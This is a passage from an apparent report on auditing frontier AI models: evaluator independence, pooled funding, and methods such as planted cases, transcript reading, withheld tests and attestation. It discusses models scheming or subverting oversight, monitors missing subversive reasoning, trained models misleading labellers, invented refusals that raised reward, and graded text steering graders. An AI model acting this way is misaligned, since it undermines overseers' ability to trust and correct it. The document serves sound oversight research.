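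Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they had done nothing improper in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

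Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to share information with an outside investigator can easily share more than the company wanted.

The effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and an employee who has read Korbak's account may well tell an evaluator as little as possible. This would weaken the pilots, in which conversations with staff are one of the main things outsiders gain. OpenAI could reduce the damage by putting in writing what its staff may discuss with evaluators.

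The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is part of the November pilots, but access in the pilots is narrower than OpenAI had promised.

### A trial with pollution auditors

No experiment shows how payment and selection affect AI evaluators, but there is a good one on environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial covering 473 factories in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator.

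About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

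Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because honest reports made penalties more likely.

Auditors who can measure correctly may still report falsely when the company they audit hires and pays them, and a different arrangement can largely fix this. That lesson applies to AI too, and the repeat checks could be adapted by having a second evaluator rerun some of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint.

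Other features of the trial are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Factory emissions can be measured with an instrument and compared with a legal limit, so the staff who repeated the measurements could show that an auditor was wrong. Two AI evaluators who disagree about whether a model is deceptive may have no comparable measurement to settle the disagreement. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, but only a few organisations can investigate a leading model's training. Even with random assignment, the developer would still control the evaluators' access.

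The trial dealt with false reports, while the terms in OpenAI's pilots create a risk of incomplete ones. Central payment might make an AI evaluator more willing to contest a redaction, but it would not give the evaluator the right to overrule it. Because the researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, the main result can't show how well central payment would work alone.

### Whether companies act on the findings

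Publishing a finding has little effect on safety if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for evidence of what companies did after findings were published. It collects 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

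Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

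The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, since the study would count either as no response. Companies may also have legal reasons not to announce that a product had a dangerous flaw. Some do give credit, including OpenAI, which says that outside reviewers' advice changed how it tested the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and that it published which suggestions it accepted and why it rejected others.

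The study does establish that readers usually can't confirm whether a developer has responded to a reported flaw. When a hospital group reads about a serious flaw in a model, there is in most cases no public record of whether the developer fixed it. Oversight bodies in industries such as drugs and energy have formal procedures for this, and the researchers recommend similar ones for AI, with follow-up checks.

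### What the rules require

Many proposals would require outside assessment, but as of December 2026 most of the rules governing it are still voluntary. In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before those standards exist.

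OpenAI says its embedded pilots are part of how it meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. Under the accord alone, the answer to two of the five questions, who chooses the evaluator and who pays, is still the developer, because the companies do the hiring.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage weakens the requirement.

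Congress could replace voluntary commitments with law, but the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), like any other bill, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027. The bill's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

A legal duty can also achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

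### Pooled funding and accreditation

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund much like the one in Gujarat. AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. At METR's estimate of $400,000 each, $10 million would cover the computing costs, but not the salaries, of 25 investigations like the one into the Hugging Face incident.

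An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set basic requirements for assessors, such as a record of finding flaws and good security. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. In the longer term, recognised accreditation bodies would certify assessors against a common standard, and insurers might charge less to companies with good assessments.

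The fund would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, the arrangement that failed at Enron. The industry would still have some influence, because companies that pay voluntarily can stop paying. A legal requirement to contribute would be more secure.

The proposal also includes rotating assessors, so that none works with one company for too long. Each rotation would lose some knowledge of the company, and this loss is probably greater in AI than in accounting. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident needed three visits to OpenAI before they understood some of its records, and a new team would have to start again. Overlapping the terms of two organisations would preserve some of that knowledge.

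Accreditation has a similar problem. If the requirements are strict, only the existing evaluators will qualify, but loose requirements let a company hire an accredited assessor that finds nothing. Krywko notes that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit of a leading AI model, so an accreditation body has little to test applicants against.

### Ties to companies and to one movement

Embedded evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people most, since a million documents can be as useless as none. It is hard to give auditors that access without some risk of capture. Short placements, and a colleague outside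 the company who reviews the conclusions, would limit the risk.

Apollo Research has published several studies jointly with OpenAI, including work on whether OpenAI's training methods prevent scheming. In a pilot, it is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight. Apollo presents this earlier work as preparation for the pilot, and it probably does make the team more effective, but it also means Apollo may have to judge methods it helped to develop or test.

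Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part in the pilots looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Refusing to sell is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may hope for another approach. OpenAI does have protocols for the pilots on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cool-off periods.

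Another criticism is that the best-known evaluators think too much alike. METR and Apollo Research both grew out of a community focused on catastrophic risks from AI. That community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of this research. Some of Anthropic's early investors came from the same circles. Evaluators with this background might look hard for scheming and pay less attention to discrimination or harm to children. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns that third-party assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

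Evaluators can reply that these groups have the relevant skills because they worked on catastrophic risks when few others did. OpenAI, not the evaluators, chose to focus the first pilots on alignment and safeguards. Support for independent evaluation also extends well beyond one movement. The open letter's signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo, who has forecast very rapid AI progress; Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts; and Joy Buolamwini, who has studied racial and gender bias in face recognition.

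Believing that AI is dangerous should, if anything, make evaluators too ready to report problems, while depending on a developer should make them too reluctant. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different subjects. An evaluator could exaggerate the evidence for scheming and, in the same report, say too little about a company's careless record-keeping.

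## Ways of checking graders and test results

A second evaluator can check the first, but then someone has to trust the second. Developers have the same problem with their own tests. A company that calls a model safer than its predecessor means that the model scored better on tests someone built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

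### The regress argument

Taken to its limit, this worry becomes an argument that nobody can ever finish checking a test result. It has three premises:

1. Nobody should rely on a result until something has checked it.
2. The verdict of a check is itself a result.
3. No checker is certain to be right, so no verdict vouches for itself.

One objection to checking graders is that every check needs another. If specialists relabel an automated judge's verdicts, someone has to check the specialists, and someone else has to check that person. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to its own proposal that language models help read the records of what AI agents did.

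They reply that checking can be far easier than doing. A model that fails at a task with thousands of steps may still be good at looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished record. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. The argument is weaker when checking is as hard as doing the task. A judge without a reference answer has to solve a hard medical question itself, and Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often accept wrong answers to questions they can't solve.

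Another reply is that different kinds of checks fail in different ways. If a program and a human reader each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing and 20% still get past.

Another way to test a checker is to use cases where the truth is already known. Someone who writes a wrong answer on purpose knows it is wrong without another judge, so the chain of checks can end there, but only for cases like the ones that person wrote.

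None of these replies provides certainty, so a reader who demands it has to accept the argument's conclusion. But the first premise sets a higher standard than most decisions need. The hospital group can reasonably rely on a figure if the remaining chance of error is small and the group knows what that chance depends on.

### Two compilers

Computer security has an example of this problem and a partial solution. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how to hide a flaw in a compiler so that reading its source code wouldn't reveal it. The attacker changes the compiler in two ways. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes again. The attacker builds this compiler and deletes the changes from the source code. The compiler still contains both changes, and so does every later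 version built with it. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely write yourself.

David A. Wheeler described a way to detect the trick in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It needs a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new, working version of the suspect compiler.
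2. Use that new version to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because each was compiled from the same source code by a program that does what that code specifies. A hidden change would make them differ. Wheeler later used the method to detect a doctored compiler.

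The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to tamper with two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Someone still has to read the source code, since the method shows only that the compiler matches its source.

Comparing two AI graders is a weaker check than comparing two compilers. Two good graders can disagree about an answer, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either is faulty. Graders are also less independent of each other than compilers usually are. Kohli's nine graders, from seven model families, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

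### Human labels and statistical correction

People can label a sample of answers, use it to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and correct the reported rate. With $s$ for the judge's sensitivity and $c$ for its specificity, as before, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{\text{reported} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

The judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, reported 14.25% when the true rate was 5%. The formula recovers it:

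$$p = \frac{0.1425 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.0425}{0.85} = 0.05.$$

Nobody knows $s$ and $c$ exactly. An error in $s$ has little effect on the estimate here. If the judge really catches 90% of harmful answers, the estimate should be 5.3%. An error in $c$ has a much larger effect, because most answers are harmless. If $c$ is 88% instead of 90%, the estimate should be 2.7%, and if it is 92%, 7.2%.

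The table shows how this uncertainty shrinks as people label more harmless answers, assuming they measure a specificity of 90% each time. It leaves out all other sources of random variation.

| Harmless answers labelled | 95% range for specificity | Resulting range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 0.1% to 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 2.9% to 7.0% |
| 2,000 | 88.7% to 91.3% | 3.5% to 6.4% |

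The first row is worse than having no judge. If people labelled about 200 random answers and counted the harmful ones, the usual confidence interval around an estimate of 5% would run from about 2% to 8%.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this by starting from the human count and using the judge only to adjust it. The version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* is

$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{sample}}),$$

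where $h$ is the rate that people found in their sample, $j_{\text{sample}}$ is the rate at which the judge flagged the same sample, and $j_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the answers that nobody labelled. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose people label 500 answers and find 30 harmful, or 6%. The judge flagged 15.2% of those answers but only 14.25% of the rest, so the sample probably contains slightly more harm than usual and the estimate should come down. For this judge, the best weight to give that difference is about 0.33, which lowers the estimate to 5.7%. With a very large set of unlabelled answers, using the judge improves precision as much as adding about 39% more human labels would. The original form of the method fixes the weight at 1, which for this judge would be less precise than ignoring it, because its many false positives add noise.

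One advantage of the older correction is that evaluators can reuse the same labels for a new model if the judge's error rates are the same on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty*, by James Fiedler at the jobs company Indeed, shows that these rates can differ widely. It summarises a judge's quality as $s + c - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any mistake in the error rates more than tenfold. In one set of simulations, a large enough difference between the two models made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. Checking whether reuse is safe requires labels for both models, which reduces the labour saved.

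*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example of the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They calculated an interval by repeating the correction 10,000 times, redrawing both the papers and GPT-5.4's error rates each time. They had to assume that the error rates were the same across all the pairs. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because three mistakes in 94 pairs are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 9%.

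No formula helps much when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer-service agents that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. It argues that without human labels, readers can't infer any limit on the true rate from a reported rate of 0%. If human labels show that a judge catches one harmful answer in five, and it flags none of 1,000 answers, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 1.5%.

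All these methods treat the human labels as correct. They also require a labelled sample that resembles the rest of the data, so labels collected before a training run are weak evidence about the model it produces.

### Planted cases

When harmful answers are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure how many a judge misses. If 1% of answers are harmful, people would have to read about 5,000 to find 50 harmful ones. Evaluators can instead write 50 harmful answers and mix them in with the rest. If the judge catches 45, it probably catches between 78% and 97% of answers like these. Airports test their staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

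Several experiments described earlier were planted tests, including the near-empty answers that fooled many judges and the violations that RAND's team added to agents' records. Planted tests can also check the software that runs and scores an evaluation. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a stored correct solution should pass every time. Both checks take almost no effort, and the first would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's airline tasks, where doing nothing scored 38%.

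Planted faults can also test auditors. In the 2025 hidden-objective exercise described earlier, all three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the one team that could only query the model didn't. This is unusually direct evidence about how much access an audit needs, at least for one kind of fault.

Planted cases only test how a checker handles faults that someone thought of. They may also be too easy, because a harmful answer written by a researcher could be blunter than one a model would produce, and a judge that recognises a test item may grade it more carefully. Evaluators can reduce both of these problems by making planted cases from altered real answers and keeping them secret.

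Stress-test sets are collections of cases that judges have already got wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces one called JudgeStressTest. A new judge that does well on it has avoided some known mistakes. But the cases come from outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the set mainly tests for false alarms, and a judge could pass it while missing a lot of real harm. A low score on such a set also doesn't measure a judge's ordinary accuracy, because the cases were chosen for being hard.

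Planted answers would also suit the untried test of favouritism described earlier, in which a pass would hurt the graded model.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript, or log, records everything an AI agent received, wrote and did during a task. Reading it can show whether the agent passed without cheating or, if it failed, whether the failure was its fault.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two language models then read each record alongside the stored answer, without being told the result, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

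A review found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The benchmark's strict measure counts a task only if the agent would succeed five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score on this measure from 20.8% to 40.0%.

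Those two averages imply that the models reliably passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, as expected if most were impossible. But a search that starts from failures mostly finds faults that lower scores. The agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so it would also get 38% on the strict measure, well above the 13 models' original average, unless the tasks have changed since Zhu and colleagues tested them. The corrected 40% could therefore still be too high or too low.

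Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the records also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often. After finishing, the team learned that other researchers had already reported many of the same faults in the benchmark. This is good evidence that careful readers can agree about what is wrong with a task.

Nobody can read every record of a large test, so it matters which ones people choose. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading some records from each score category, some that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since those may involve a shortcut. The paper is by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes, METR and several other organisations.

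In the researchers' own example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of 40 hacking challenges, and some records showed it refusing to continue because a step was too dangerous. The researchers searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to count the refusals, but found only a few and missed others because models refuse in many ways. A language model can recognise more of them, but it is also an automated judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check such scanners against human labels, and to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model under test.

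Evaluators can estimate how many cases a search missed by having two people or programs search separately. Suppose one finds 20 cases of cheating, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's cases. If it also found half of all cases, there are 30 in total. The two searchers found 25 different cases between them, so they missed 5. The estimate will be too low if both searchers overlook the same subtle cases, which is likely when both are language models.

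A transcript can leave out information needed to interpret a model's behavior. For example, the model may have suspected it was being tested without writing that down, or the harness may have failed to record an instruction that would have made a strange action look reasonable.

### Withheld test data

A model may do well on public questions because it has seen them before. Keeping questions private prevents this, and evaluators can measure the effect by comparing scores on public and withheld questions of equal difficulty. With small sets, this comparison can miss a real difference. For a model that gets about half the questions right, detecting a ten-point difference four times out of five takes roughly 390 questions of each kind. Epoch AI had only 53 withheld problems for the three easier tiers of FrontierMath.

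In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of withheld tests. According to NIST's road map (2026), organisations can take part in two ways. Data providers supply a private dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty.

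The programme started with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum computing, genomics and video. NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, but hasn't set dates. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few datasets shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement.

NIST has no model of its own to promote, so the programme addresses biased reporting as well as the risk that models have already seen the questions. But participation is voluntary, and a developer that expects a bad score can decline to take part. Mistakes may also last longer because outsiders can't inspect the secret questions and stored answers. FrontierMath was mostly private, and Epoch AI eventually had to address errors in 42% of its problems.

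Withheld questions can also leak gradually. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the evaluator has to send the questions to them. Even if the model runs elsewhere, a developer that submits many versions and sees every score can select the version that happens to suit the hidden questions. Evaluators can limit submissions or periodically replace the questions, though replacing them makes old and new scores harder to compare.

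### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A published score may come from a different model than the one customers get, as with Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Cryptography can rule this out without requiring the developer to reveal its model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, but nobody can work out the weights from it. For each test question, the developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind this code produced this answer to this question. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the model.

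Such a proof is quick to check but slow to make. *zkLLM* (2024) describes a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for the 1,000 answers in the invented example would take more than ten days on one machine, and the leading models are much larger. Newer systems may be faster, but proofs would have to take far less time before anyone could use them on a long test of an AI agent.

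Secure hardware adds much less overhead. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of which program and data it loaded. A 2024 benchmark study of Nvidia's H100 chips found that this mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and had almost no effect on the speed of larger models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in a protected area. This arrangement lets an auditor test a model without seeing the model itself or showing the developer the questions.

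Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the physical security of the machine. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, which allowed researchers to forge attestations. The attack needs physical access to the computer, so it is less of a concern if the threat is a remote hacker than if it is the developer, who may own the building where the computer is kept.

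Neither method can show whether the test was any good. In the invented example, a perfect set of proofs would establish that the stated model answered the 1,000 prompts and that the stated judge read the answers and marked 20 as harmful. The proofs would not show that the judge missed 38 harmful answers.

A proof of one run also doesn't rule out other runs that the developer didn't disclose. To rule those out, the developer would have to record every run in a log that nobody can secretly edit, and outsiders would need a way to know that the log covers every computer. Brundage and colleagues include such logs in their highest level of audit, along with dismantling sample chips to look for tampering. For a lower level, they propose a less demanding approach, comparing the statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public one.

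### Assessing stated claims

The methods so far each test one part of an evaluation. Evaluators can also start from the conclusion by asking a developer to state exactly what it believes about its model, then look for evidence for and against it. Apollo Research proposes using this method in embedded evaluations to check developers' safety claims.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims it thinks a developer must be able to make about models subverting their developers. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo examines the same four subjects.

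| Claim | Evidence that could disprove it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which subverting oversight earned a higher score |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | One test that reliably brings it out |
| No model attempted it inside the company | One attempt in the company's records |
| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples that the monitoring misses |

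The evidence column is illustrative. The fourth claim is the easiest to test because evaluators can create the cases themselves. The third depends on the company having kept complete records.

Checking the first claim requires what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, in which outsiders examine checkpoints, training tasks and reward signals from the whole run, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. This is one of the few proposals that directly address whether a score still measured the same thing after the developer trained on it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, such an assessment could have shown the policy's answers turning into invented refusals while its reward kept rising.

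A precise claim is useful because evidence could show that it is false. For example, evidence could disprove "no model attempted subversion in internal use between March and June", but not "we take safety seriously". However, a developer may choose claims that it knows it can defend, and a clean result doesn't cover risks that nobody made a claim about.

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) complement this approach by indicating how much an auditor took on trust in reaching a verdict on a claim. The readiness estimates below date from January 2026. The estimates for the top two levels assume that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain.

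| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in records that auditors didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
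| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and review records of how it made decisions, which should reveal whether it publishes only its best runs. At AAL-3, auditors must still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. AAL-4 would include several independent teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and attacks on the verification system itself.

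The paper also proposes a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The regress argument applies here too, because auditors also need checking. Under the proposal, the chain of checks would end with this body, whose standards would need government approval. The public could hold the body responsible, though it could still make mistakes.

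### Which premises the methods can test

The methods cover the grader and the software better than the people and companies around them. Two of the nine premises have no test in use. The first is that the grader favours no outcome. Researchers have a plausible design for testing this but no established procedure. The second is that outside evaluators were free to report what they found. Checking this requires comparing the published report with what the evaluator wanted to publish, which readers can't see. An oversight body that receives unredacted reports could make the comparison, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3, but readers would then have to trust that body.

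| Premise | Methods that test it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is accurate on these outputs | Human-labelled samples; planted cases | The labels are right and the sample is typical |
| The graded text can't steer the grader | Planted attacks | Nobody has found a better attack |
| The score keeps its meaning in training | New human labels after training; training-run assessment | The trained model doesn't mislead the people labelling it |
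| The test machinery measures the task | Do-nothing agents and stored solutions; transcript reading | The logs are complete |
| The grader's errors are independent of the graded model | Separate human labels for each model | People don't share the same blind spots |
| The grader favours no outcome | None in use | The verdict would be the same whatever followed from it |
| The tester chose and reported fairly | Withheld data, for earlier exposure only; sampled records at AAL-2 | The unsampled records contain no hidden runs |
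| Outsiders could see enough | Planted faults for auditors to find | Real faults are no harder to find than planted ones |
| Outsiders were free to report | None | The published report omits nothing important |
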